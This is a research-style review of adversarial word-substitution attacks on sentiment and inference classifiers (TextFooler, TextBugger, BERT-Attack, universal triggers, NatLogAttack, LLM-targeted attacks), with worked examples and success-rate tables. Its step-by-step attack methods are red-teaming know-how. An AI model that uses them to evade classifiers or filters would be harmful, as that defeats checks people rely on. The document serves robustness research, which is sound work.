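Short reviews with one label each are convenient for an attacker. With only two possible labels, an attack succeeds when the model switches to the other one, and there is no answer text to score. Many words in a review also have little effect on its sentiment, so an attacker can replace "film" with "movie" or change an actor's name without changing the correct label.

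Attacking a short text also takes fewer queries. A method that tests the importance of every word needs at least one query per word, or about 20 for an average MR excerpt and 215 for an average IMDB review. People can also check short excerpts quickly. Researchers typically use MR or SST-2 for attacks on single sentences and IMDB to see whether the same attack works on longer texts.

### TextFooler on one sentence

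*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the TextFooler attack. Suppose a classifier labels the invented review "The jokes are tired and the ending feels rushed" as negative, with a confidence of 0.97. The attack then works as follows.

1. It removes each word in turn and records how far the confidence in "negative" falls. Without "tired" the confidence is 0.71, a drop of 0.26. Without "rushed" it is 0.80, a drop of 0.17. Removing "jokes", "feels" or "ending" makes little difference. The attack skips common function words such as "the" and "and", and starts with "tired".
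2. It looks up near-synonyms of "tired". The software represents words as vectors adjusted to place synonyms close together, and takes up to 50 of the nearest words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Morris and colleagues give 0.5 as the original threshold.) Suppose it finds "weary", "exhausted", "sleepy" and "fatigue".
3. It discards "fatigue", which is a noun, because a replacement must be the same part of speech as the original.
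4. It puts each remaining word into the sentence and uses a separate model to compare the meaning of the result with that of the earlier text. If "sleepy" changes the meaning too much, it drops out.
5. It queries the classifier with the remaining versions. "Weary" lowers the confidence to 0.62 and "exhausted" to 0.66. Neither changes the label, so the attack keeps "weary" and moves on to "rushed".
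6. For "rushed", both "hurried" and "hasty" lower the confidence in "negative" below 0.5. When several replacements change the label, the attack picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, in this case "hurried".

The result is "The jokes are weary and the ending feels hurried". A reader would still call this negative, but the classifier now labels it positive, so it is a valid adversarial example. The search is greedy, meaning it keeps the best replacement at each step and doesn't go back to try other combinations. It can therefore miss an adversarial example that needs a different early choice.

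In symbols, if F(x) is the classifier's confidence in the original label for text x, the importance of a word w is

I(w) = F(x) − F(x without w)

If removing the word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label to the word's importance score. With two labels, this doubles the score.

In the paper's description, step 4 compares the meaning of each new version with that of the original sentence, but in the pseudocode it uses the current, partly altered sentence for the comparison. With the pseudocode's method, several small changes could each pass the check and together change the meaning considerably.

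Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking matters by attacking randomly chosen words while changing the same share of the text. BERT's accuracy on MR was 68.3% under this random attack and 11.5% under the full attack. Removing the sentence-similarity check from the full attack lowered accuracy to 6.2% but produced worse text. In a sentence about animated faces, the full attack replaced "expressive" with "affective", and the version without the check replaced it with "diction".

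### Misspellings and predicted words

TextBugger, the attack that Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) described in *TextBugger*, is slightly older and also misspells words. When it has access only to the model's outputs, it first classifies each sentence of a review separately to find those that most strongly support the current label. It then ranks the words in those sentences by removing them one at a time, and tries up to five changes to each important word:

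- inserting a space
- deleting a letter from inside the word
- swapping two neighbouring letters inside the word
- replacing a letter with a similar-looking character or one next to it on the keyboard, as in "fo0lish"
- replacing the word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a vector space

The attack keeps whichever change lowers the model's confidence most. Misspellings work well against older networks with a fixed vocabulary, because these networks treat every word outside it as the same "unknown" word. Writing "fo0lish" has much the same effect as deleting "foolish", although a person can still read it. BERT breaks unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so it may keep some information from a misspelled word.

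Replacing a word with its nearest neighbour in a word-vector model can change the opinion a sentence expresses, whereas a recognisable misspelling preserves it. Li, Ji and colleagues observed that "better" can be the nearest neighbour of "worst" in some models, because the two words occur in similar contexts. They used GloVe vectors instead to avoid this, but Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) objected in *BERT-ATTACK* that closeness in GloVe does not guarantee similar meaning either.

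BERT-Attack gets its candidate replacements from a masked language model, which has learned to predict missing words from the surrounding text. It uses a BERT not trained on the sentiment task to find replacements that fool a BERT that was. BERT-Attack differs from TextFooler in three main ways.

It ranks words by replacing each with a mask instead of deleting it, so the sentence keeps its length. It then gives the complete sentence to the masked language model and takes the most probable words at each position. Li, Ma and colleagues leave the original word unmasked here because, if "cat" were masked in a sentence such as "I like the cat", the model might suggest "dog". One pass through the model produces candidates for every position. The attack also omits the part-of-speech check, on the assumption that words predicted from context will usually fit the grammar.

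A word that fits the context can still have the opposite meaning. In "the acting was superb", "awful" and "excellent" fit equally well in place of "superb", so for sentiment tasks the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

### The original results

Neither the TextFooler paper nor the BERT-Attack paper includes a test on SST-2. The closest evidence comes from MR, IMDB and Yelp, a collection of customer reviews. The table gives results on 1,000 test items from each dataset, against BERT fine-tuned on that dataset.

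| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | TextFooler | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 95.6% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 95.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |

The Yelp figures for TextFooler come from the BERT-Attack paper. In the TextFooler paper, Jin and colleagues report slightly higher clean accuracy and more queries, but the same accuracy under attack.

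On MR, TextFooler had a success rate of about 87% and changed roughly three words in a 20-word excerpt. It changed a smaller share of the words in the longer IMDB reviews, but still about 13 per review. BERT-Attack lowered accuracy only a little further than TextFooler. Its main improvement was using about 60% fewer queries on both IMDB and Yelp.

BERT was more robust than the older networks in the same experiment. On MR, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, from 80.7% to 3.1%, and that of a convolutional network from 78.0% to 2.8%. For attacks on an LSTM on IMDB, Jin and colleagues reported that TextBugger had a success rate of 86.7% and changed 6.9% of the words, while TextFooler had a success rate of 99.7% and changed 5.1%.

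TextBugger also worked on commercial services. Li, Ji and colleagues reported a 100% success rate against Amazon's sentiment service on IMDB reviews. In one review, altering "unfortunately", "terrible" and "weak" changed the service's classification from negative to positive. In the paper's user study, human readers correctly classified 94.9% of the altered texts.

### When one word carries the label

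A short review may contain only one or two words that express an opinion, so replacing one of them can change the correct label. In an example from Socher and colleagues, a film is "one of the most compelling variations on this theme". Replacing "most" with "least" makes the description negative.

Replacing a word with a near-synonym can reverse a review's sentiment. Most readers would call the invented review "A childlike film about a boy and his kite" positive. An attack might replace "childlike" with "childish", which is also an adjective and has a similar literal meaning. Because the other eight words stay the same, software may rate the two sentences as very similar. But calling a film "childish" is a criticism. A classifier that changes its prediction to negative is correct, even though the attack counts the change as an error.

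TextFooler ranks words by their effect on the model's confidence and tries to replace the most influential ones first. If the classifier has learned the task well, many of these will be the words that express the reviewer's opinion. The attack therefore concentrates on the words whose replacement is most likely to change the correct label.

Jin and colleagues asked two people to label original and altered versions of 100 MR sentences, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. The altered sentences came from attacks on the LSTM, so this figure doesn't directly measure the validity of the attacks on BERT. The attacks also used the original similarity thresholds, which Morris and colleagues later found too loose.

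SST-2's two labels also make some substitutions hard to judge. If an attack changes "good performances" to "adequate performances", a reader may consider the sentence no longer positive but not negative either. The reader could choose a neutral or weaker label on SST-5, but neither SST-2 label is clearly right, so a change in the classifier's prediction is weak evidence of a fault.

Word substitution also doesn't test how models handle negation, one of the treebank's original concerns. Socher and colleagues negated 21 positive sentences, for example turning a sentence about liking every minute of a film into one about not liking a single minute. Their new network correctly switched from positive to negative for 15 of the 21 sentences (71.4%), while a classifier based on single words and word pairs did so for four (19.0%). The failures to switch are cases of overstability, so TextFooler cannot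 find them.

### Using an LLM's stated confidence

TextFooler and BERT-Attack rely on the model's confidence scores, which many commercial LLM services do not provide. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) describes an attack that instead prompts the LLM to state its confidence. For each version of a review, the attack prompts the model once for 20 guesses at the label and once for its confidence in each guess, on a five-step scale from "Highest" to "Lowest".

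The software converts each rating into points, from five for "Highest" to one for "Lowest", and adds the points for each label to a small starting value. If α(c) is the total for label c, its estimated probability is

μ(c) = α(c) / sum of α over all labels

The rest resembles TextFooler. The standard version randomly selects up to five words, tries near-synonyms of each and keeps a replacement if it lowers the estimated probability of the current label. It accepts only texts whose similarity to the original is at least 0.84.

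The method depends on a model's stated confidence being at least somewhat related to its accuracy. Formento and colleagues measured the average gap between the two on SST-2 and found about 13 percentage points for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and 3 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o. An imperfect estimate can still guide the search, since the attack only has to identify which replacements lower the model's confidence.

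Unlike the older results, these include SST-2:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90.6% | 72.7% | 19.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 71.8% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 82.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o, wider search | 95.0% | 68.0% | 28.4% |

The attack did better than three existing methods that use only the model's output labels. SSPAttack, the best of the three against Llama-3-8B, succeeded 9.7% of the time and averaged 83 queries per successful attack, compared with 26 queries for the new method. Like other labels-only attacks, SSPAttack uses many of its queries to restore words after the label has changed.

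These rates are far below TextFooler's 87% against BERT on MR, but LLMs may not be that much more robust, because TextFooler could change as many words as it needed and choose from up to 50 synonyms for each, while the standard attack on the LLMs was limited to five words and fewer synonyms. When Formento and colleagues increased the number of synonyms per word from 1 to 50 in a smaller test on Llama-3-8B, the success rate rose from 8.2% to 32.6%. The wider search against GPT-4o used 50 synonyms, changed up to ten words and ranked the words by importance first. It nearly doubled the success rate but needed 108 queries per successful attack instead of 42.

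The GPT-4o figures also come from a small sample. The standard attack succeeded on 14 of 96 correctly classified sentences, and the wider one on 27 of 95. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 9% to 23% for the standard attack and 20% to 38% for the wider one.

Most of the LLM experiments used a setting that makes the model give nearly the same answer each time. With a setting that allows more randomness, the attack's success rate against Llama-3-8B rose from 19.7% to 35.8%. Some of this increase may come from answers that would have varied even without a word change. To check, researchers could submit each original sentence as many times as the attack submits altered ones and count how often the label changes.

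Some of the successful examples also have the weakness described above. In one SST-2 review, the attack changed "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama-3-8B's prediction switched from positive to negative. Formento and colleagues treat the altered sentence as positive, but "refreshingly" expressed much of the praise, and "blithely" can suggest carelessness. In another review, "good enough" became "appropriate enough". The model's prediction for that review was almost evenly split before the attack, so a small change was enough to flip it.

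The same paper reports higher success rates on two datasets unrelated to sentiment. On AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics, the attack succeeded in 30.7% of attempts against Llama-3-8B and 38.3% against Mistral-7B. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several reasoning steps, the rates were 45.7% and 39.3%. Both models had clean accuracy of only about 60% on StrategyQA, where guessing would give about 50%. Many of their correct answers may therefore have been guesses, which small changes in wording can easily reverse.

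### Attacks prepared on other models

An attacker can avoid most queries to the target model by preparing the altered text on other models, but TextFooler's examples did not transfer well. Jin and colleagues took altered IMDB reviews that had fooled one model and gave them to two others, which still classified between 75% and 90% of them correctly.

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed specifically to transfer between models. It uses a group of substitute models and varies their weights between runs, because the attacker doesn't know which one most resembles the target. In each run, it replaces important words with synonyms that lower the group's weighted confidence. It first changes more of the text than the limit allows, then undoes the least useful changes until the text is within the limit.

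The attacker selects ten of the resulting candidates, favoring those that still mislead the substitute models after small further changes. A text that works only with one exact wording is less likely to fool an unfamiliar model. The attacker then sends the ten texts to the target, and the attack succeeds if any of them changes the label.

The LLM results come from AG News and Yelp, with none for SST-2 or MR. Accuracy under attack in the table is calculated from the paper's clean accuracy and success rate.

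| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yelp | 94.2% | 33.0% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Yelp | 93.6% | 25.4% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yelp | 95.0% | 33.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | AG News | 81.6% | 50.0% | 38.7% |
| Mistral-7B | AG News | 75.0% | 43.8% | 41.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | AG News | 82.4% | 55.8% | 32.3% |

An earlier transfer attack that used TextFooler on a group of models succeeded in only 9% to 17% of its attempts against these LLMs. The new method is better at changing the predicted label, but Liu and colleagues report no human judgements of whether the original labels are still correct for the altered texts. Their examples against BERT include a valid, if odd, replacement of "wonderful" with "extraordinaire" in an MR review. Another example, from an IMDB review, changes "good performances" to "adequate performances"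 and an "engaging" story to an "implicate" one.

On MR, the attack succeeded against BERT 70.2% of the time with ten queries, while TextFooler succeeded 47.1% of the time with 100. This comparison counts only queries to the target, although the new attack also makes many calls to its substitute models. The limit of 100 queries also puts TextFooler at a disadvantage, since it used 166 per excerpt in the original MR experiment. The limit is more severe on IMDB, where TextFooler needs about 215 queries just to rank the words of an average review. It would usually run out before replacing any of them, which mostly explains its 7.1% success rate on that dataset.

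The clean accuracies on MR raise another doubt. Liu and colleagues report 96.7% for BERT and 94.6% for a convolutional network, while similar models in the TextFooler experiments reached 86.0% and 78.0%. They don't explain the difference. Their models may have seen test sentences in training, which could easily happen by accident because MR and the treebank share so much text. If so, the attack measured how well the models recognise altered versions of sentences they had already seen.

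Clean accuracy also differs between the two LLM papers. Llama-3-8B classified 81.6% of AG News stories correctly in the transfer experiment but only 61.6% in the stated-confidence experiment, where it had to give 20 guesses per story. The prompt may be one reason for the gap, and it may also affect how easily the model changes its answer. The newest model attacked in either paper is an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so these success rates cannot be applied directly to the much stronger LLMs available in late 2026.

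## SNLI and the clues annotators left

Each SNLI item has two sentences and a label describing how they relate. An attacker who substitutes words therefore has more ways to change the model's answer than with a single film review, but also more ways to change the correct answer by accident. Even without an attacker, a classifier can often guess the label from only one of the two sentences, which is another weakness of SNLI.

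### How workers wrote the pairs

Earlier inference datasets with careful human labels had at most a few thousand training pairs, too few for large neural networks. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected far more for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowdworkers captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 photo captions, but not the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The caption became the premise, and the three sentences became hypotheses labeled entailment, neutral and contradiction. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, including 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing.

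Earlier datasets left it unclear whether the two sentences in a pair described the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. SNLI ties both sentences to one photograph, so such a pair counts as a contradiction.

Four more workers labeled each of about 57,000 pairs, including all the development and test pairs. A label became official if at least three of the five workers, counting the one who wrote the hypothesis, chose it, as happened for 98% of the pairs. All five agreed on only 58%, and in 6.8% the majority overruled the hypothesis writer. Agreement was lowest on neutral pairs. An attack on SNLI therefore often starts from a pair whose label was already open to dispute.

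### Guessing the label without the premise

Bowman and colleagues included one example in their instructions to workers. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", they suggested "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers used the same devices throughout the dataset. To write a true sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or left out a number or a person's gender. To write one that might be true, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". To write a false one, they used a negation or said the people in the photo were sleeping, which contradicts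 almost any activity in a caption. Together, these patterns, called annotation artefacts, reveal many of the labels, though they don't make any single item wrong.

The length of a hypothesis is another clue. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, because workers added details, and a similar share of those with five words or fewer are entailed. Some workers wrote a true sentence by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

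Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly each word points to a label:

p(label | word) = hypotheses with that word and label / all hypotheses with that word

Among the hypotheses counted, every one containing "Nobody" was a contradiction. So were 95% of those containing "sleeps", while 93% of those containing "tall" were neutral and 90% of those containing "instrument" were entailments. Most such words are rare, so each one reveals the labels of only a small part of the dataset.

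Both groups then trained hypothesis-only baselines, which are classifiers given the hypothesis without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that relies on single words and word pairs, which labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. Poliak and colleagues' neural network reached 69.0%. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 34%.

Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten inference datasets, and on six of them their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request. The classifier gained nothing on SICK, where software made the sentence pairs and people only judged them.

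A high hypothesis-only score shows that the clues exist, but a model that reads both sentences might not use them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had mislabelled. They then tested three pre-BERT networks that read both sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

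| Model | All pairs | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |

The models did 21 to 23 points worse on the hard pairs, which Gururangan and colleagues take as evidence that the models rely heavily on the clues. The models cannot rely on the clues entirely, since a model that guessed exactly as fastText does would score zero on the hard pairs. Some of the gap probably arises because pairs with disputed labels are more likely to end up in the hard set, and a model will do worse on those whatever method it uses.

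Filtering a dataset in this way doesn't remove its artefacts either. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in entailed and neutral pairs, and a new classifier can learn that "no" means the pair is not a contradiction.

### The same clues in text written by LLMs

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested whether the clues disappear when a language model writes the hypotheses instead of hurried workers. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B almost the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Each LLM wrote hypotheses for a third of the training premises and all of the evaluation premises.

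The clues were stronger in the LLMs' text. A hypothesis-only BERT scored between 86% and 96% when trained and tested on one LLM's hypotheses, compared with 72% when trained and tested on SNLI. The clues also carried over from human to LLM text, since the BERT trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's.

GPT-4's hypotheses were far more repetitive than the workers'. The word "swimming" appears about 16,300 times in its training hypotheses, and 92% of those uses are in contradictions. The set has about 133,600 pairs, so roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming. Proebsting and Poliak considered whether the LLMs had memorised SNLI, but GPT-4's hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premise and label. Bad labels can't explain the result either, since the researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs,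 and with 92.7% of SNLI's.

The three LLMs date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their wording more. But the cause seems to be partly the task, which requires thousands of short sentences of three fixed kinds after a single example. So researchers who use an LLM to write new test items, perhaps to avoid contamination, have the same reason to run a hypothesis-only baseline as those who hire people.

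### One word replaced

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, made a challenge set in which the label depends only on word knowledge. They took premises from SNLI's training set and created each hypothesis by replacing one word, or occasionally a short phrase, in the premise. A synonym or a more general word should give entailment, and a word that can't describe the same thing as the original should give contradiction, as when a man holding a saxophone becomes a man holding an electric guitar.

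The researchers used only replacement words that already occur in SNLI's training set, so no model could fail because a word was new to it. Three crowdworkers checked each pair, and the researchers discarded it if any of them found the new sentence ungrammatical or incorrect, which left 8,193 pairs. The researchers estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, higher than the 87.7% for SNLI's test set, so the new pairs were easier for people. The table gives accuracy for models trained on SNLI.

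| Model | SNLI test set | One-word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM, a version of ESIM that uses WordNet | 88.6% | 83.5% |

A program that only looked up the two words in WordNet scored 85.8%. But 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would have scored 87.4%, more than anything Glockner and colleagues tested. For this reason, they recommend using the set only alongside SNLI's own test set.

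The skew also makes the errors easier to interpret. The models were overstable: they often failed to notice that the one different word mattered. Decomposable Attention got 97.5% of the synonym pairs right but only 2.1% of those that swapped ordinal numbers, such as "fifth" and "16th". (HANS, a later challenge set, tests the same reliance on shared words with changes in sentence structure.)

Word vectors made the problem worse. Decomposable Attention's accuracy was 46.2% when the two contradicting words had moderately similar vectors, with a cosine between 0.5 and 0.6, but 20.2% when the cosine was above 0.9. ESIM, which adjusts its vectors during training, had learned many of these contradictions one by one. Its accuracy was 40.2% on word pairs that had never appeared on opposite sides of a training contradiction, and 98.5% on pairs that had done so at least 100 times. LLMs train on far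 more text and have probably seen most of these word pairs often, so the 2018 scores are weak evidence of how LLMs would perform.

### Pairs that people rewrote

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to edit SNLI pairs so that a different label applied, without making unnecessary changes. Some workers edited only the hypothesis and others only the premise. Each group rewrote every pair twice, once for each of the other two labels.

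One premise describes a woman washing dishes on a river bank, with the neutral hypothesis "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping". A worker deleted "while camping" so that the premise entailed the hypothesis. In another pair, the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicted a premise about an older man with glasses. One edit changed it to "The man wears glasses", which the premise entails, and another changed it to "The man wears bifocals", which is neutral. Three other workers judged each new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The final set has 6,664 revised pairs for training, 800 for validation and 1,600 for testing, half with a new premise and half with a new hypothesis.

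The revised premises are a precise test for artefacts, because the same hypothesis now appears once with each of the three labels. A hypothesis-only classifier must give all three pairs the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right. If it was right about the original pair, it is wrong about both revised ones, and if it was wrong about the original, it is right about one of the two. For a classifier that gets a share h of the original pairs right,

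accuracy on revised premises = (1 − h) / 2

With h at 69%, this comes to 15.5%, less than half the accuracy of random guessing. Kaushik and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only network with 69% accuracy on the original pairs did drop below a blind baseline on the revised data. When they trained it on hypotheses from both the original and revised pairs, its accuracy was barely above chance.

When trained on original pairs, BERT, which saw both sentences, lost more than 30 points on revised premises. A BERT model trained on revised premises did similarly badly on the originals, so the editors seem to have left patterns of their own. Training on both together improved accuracy considerably on all the test sets.

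Kaushik and colleagues also had workers reverse the sentiment of about 2,400 IMDB reviews. An LSTM trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of them correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones. After training on both, it scored 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the rewritten reviews. The higher score suggests that the rewritten reviews are easier, perhaps because workers reversed the sentiment with conspicuous phrases. For example, one worker turned a "captivating" thriller into a "mind numbing" one. BERT's accuracy fell less than the LSTM's on the rewritten reviews, although it fell sharply on SNLI.

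### One fixed word for every pair

If a model relies on give-away words, an attacker can use them against it. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string that pushes a model towards a chosen wrong label when placed in front of any input. Let L be the model's loss for the wrong label y*, which is low when the model considers y* likely. The attack looks for the trigger t that minimises the average loss over many texts x:

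average over x of L(y*, f(t; x))

The search needs the model's gradients. It starts by adding a neutral trigger, such as "the", to a batch of examples. It then uses the gradient to estimate how much replacing the current trigger word with each word in the vocabulary would lower the average loss. The attack tries the most promising words, keeps the best and repeats this on new batches. Anyone can then use the resulting trigger without further access to the model.

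On SNLI, the trigger is a single word added before the hypothesis. Wallace and colleagues searched for trigger words using Decomposable Attention and ESIM, and also tested the words on a version of Decomposable Attention that uses ELMo, an early method of representing words in context. The table gives accuracy on the test set.

| Correct label | Word added | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | The same with ELMo |
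|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

With "nobody" added before the hypothesis, Decomposable Attention labelled 99.43% of the entailed pairs as contradictions. Poliak and colleagues found "nobody" only in contradictions. Their list also includes "sleeping", "sleeps" and "no", and the first two are among the five strongest triggers for neutral pairs. "Sad", another trigger for entailed pairs, is one of the adjectives that workers added to make a hypothesis neutral. Wallace and colleagues likewise conclude that the triggers match known biases in the dataset. The search found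 these artefacts through the models' gradients, without prior information about them.

These altered pairs may not all be valid examples. "Nobody" in front of a sentence fragment such as "sleeping on a bench" reads as a real negation, and "sad" in front of "man playing guitar" adds a claim that the premise may not support. Any unsupported addition makes an entailed hypothesis neutral, but a hypothesis that contradicts its premise usually still does after an adverb is added. Part of the difference between the labels in the table may therefore come from changes in the correct answer. But most hypotheses are complete sentences, and putting "nobody" in front of "Some men are playing a sport" is ungrammatical. The model confidently called almost every such pair a contradiction, which a careful reader would not do.

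Triggers also work on the datasets in the two previous sections. On SST-2, Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express sentiment from their search, which returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding this phrase before positive sentences reduced an LSTM's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" before negative sentences reduced accuracy on those from 86.6% to 23.6%. These words express no opinion of the film, so a reader would still give the original label.

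On SQuAD, the trigger contains the attacker's desired answer, surrounded by words that lead the model to choose it. Unlike an AddAny string, the same trigger is used for every question of a given type. A trigger built around the name "donald trump" made BiDAF give exactly that answer to 48.3% of the 1,109 "who" questions. The same string succeeded between 4.2% and 21.9% of the time on three other models. However, a trigger designed against BiDAF for "why" questions worked better on another model, succeeding on 31.6% of those questions against BiDAF and 49.7% against a model with ELMo.

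### Why a synonym can break the relation

TextFooler can attack SNLI as it does film reviews, by replacing words with near-synonyms, but a swap that would be harmless in a review can change the correct SNLI label. Suppose the premise is "A woman is feeding a poodle" and the hypothesis is "A woman is feeding a dog", with the label entailment. If an attack replaces "dog" with "hound", the hypothesis on its own means almost the same. But a poodle is not usually called a hound, so the premise no longer clearly entails the hypothesis, and a model that changes its answer may be right.

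The direction of a change matters too. In the same pair, the hypothesis still follows if "dog" becomes "animal", but it becomes neutral if "dog" becomes "puppy". The rule is reversed in the premise, where a more specific word keeps the label but a more general one may not, as with "guitar" and "instrument" earlier. A check that measures only the similarity between the old and new sentences cannot distinguish these cases.

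Li, Ma and colleagues report in the BERT-Attack paper that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 20.8% when it altered the premise and 4.0% when it altered the hypothesis. The attack was less successful on premises even though they gave it more words to change, averaging 14.1 words against 8.3 for hypotheses. This may be because a premise contains details the hypothesis never mentions, and changing them doesn't affect the label. BERT may also rely on give-away words in the hypothesis. Or changes to the hypothesis may alter the correct label more often and still count as successes. Telling these causes apart would require human judgements of the altered pairs.

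### Using logic to control the label

*NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) bases its attack on these directions, using natural logic, a system for drawing inferences directly from the wording of sentences. The attack can substitute synonyms or more general terms in an entailed hypothesis, and synonyms or more specific terms in a contradictory one. Negation reverses the directions, since someone who threw no balls also threw no tennis balls. A parser therefore first works out which rule applies to each word.

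WordNet then supplies the replacements, and the attack can also insert or delete adjectives, adverbs and phrases. A small language model keeps the most fluent candidates, up to 100, and the attack tries them in order. If none works, the attack starts another round from the candidate that lowered the target model's confidence most, with a limit of 500 attempts per pair.

The rule for neutral pairs is less reliable. It allows more specific terms, but a more specific hypothesis can contradict the premise. If the premise is "The woman is not holding a dog", the hypothesis "The woman is holding an animal" is neutral, but "The woman is holding a dog" is a contradiction. Zheng and Zhu therefore had at least three crowdworkers judge each altered pair, and counted a success only if the majority agreed with the intended label. The table gives these human-validated success rates on SNLI.

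| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| NatLogAttack | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| TextFooler | 34.5% | 30.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 31.6% | 34.9% |
| PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet | 29.9% | 35.5% |

The logic rules gave NatLogAttack a lead of only about one point over the best rival on each model, but it needed fewer queries. When attacking BERT, it used 43 on average, compared with 58 for TextFooler. Its lead was larger on MED, a dataset that tests this kind of reasoning, where it reached 56.9% when attacking BERT and TextFooler reached 47.3%.

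TextFooler's 34.5% is far below the 94.5% success rate that Morris and colleagues had measured for it against BERT on SNLI, without asking people about the labels. The two experiments used different copies of BERT and different samples, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that well over half of TextFooler's apparent successes on SNLI are not valid examples. In one of Zheng and Zhu's MED examples, TextFooler changed "Betty lives in Germany" to "Betty dies in Germany", which no longer follows from her living in Berlin.

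NatLogAttack's examples can be logically correct but very odd. For instance, it added "on trampoline" to a sentence about not speaking German. A model that fails on such a sentence has made a logical error, but perhaps not one it would make on ordinary text.

Zheng and Zhu also tested for overstability with label-flipping attacks, in which an edit changes the correct label and the attack succeeds if the model keeps its old answer. When they changed "nice hat" to "nice straw hat" in a hypothesis about a woman in a nice big hat, RoBERTa still answered "entailment". Attacks that turned entailed pairs into neutral ones had a validated success rate of 56.8% against RoBERTa on SNLI. They took 2.6 queries on average, while label-preserving attacks on the same model took about 45. Turning contradictions into entailments, usually by adding a phrase such as "It is not true that", succeeded 36.4% of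 the time.

### A trained attacker in 2026

The attacks so far choose replacements by fixed rules. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, instead trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful outputs. The attacker is itself a BERT that suggests words for positions in a text. In training, it replaced words at random positions in SNLI pairs and received a reward equal to the fall in the target's confidence in the correct label:

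reward = C(correct label | original pair) − C(correct label | altered pair)

The attack ranks the words of the hypothesis as TextFooler does, then tries up to 40 suggestions for each of the three most important positions. The target was a BERT classifier fine-tuned on the same dataset.

| Attack on SNLI hypotheses | Accuracy under attack | Queries | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.03% | 13 | 0.65 |
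| The same attacker without training | 5.73% | 18 | 0.60 |
| TextFooler | 4.00% | 60 | 0.45 |
| Four labels-only attacks | 1.30% | 1,000 | 0.35 to 0.54 |

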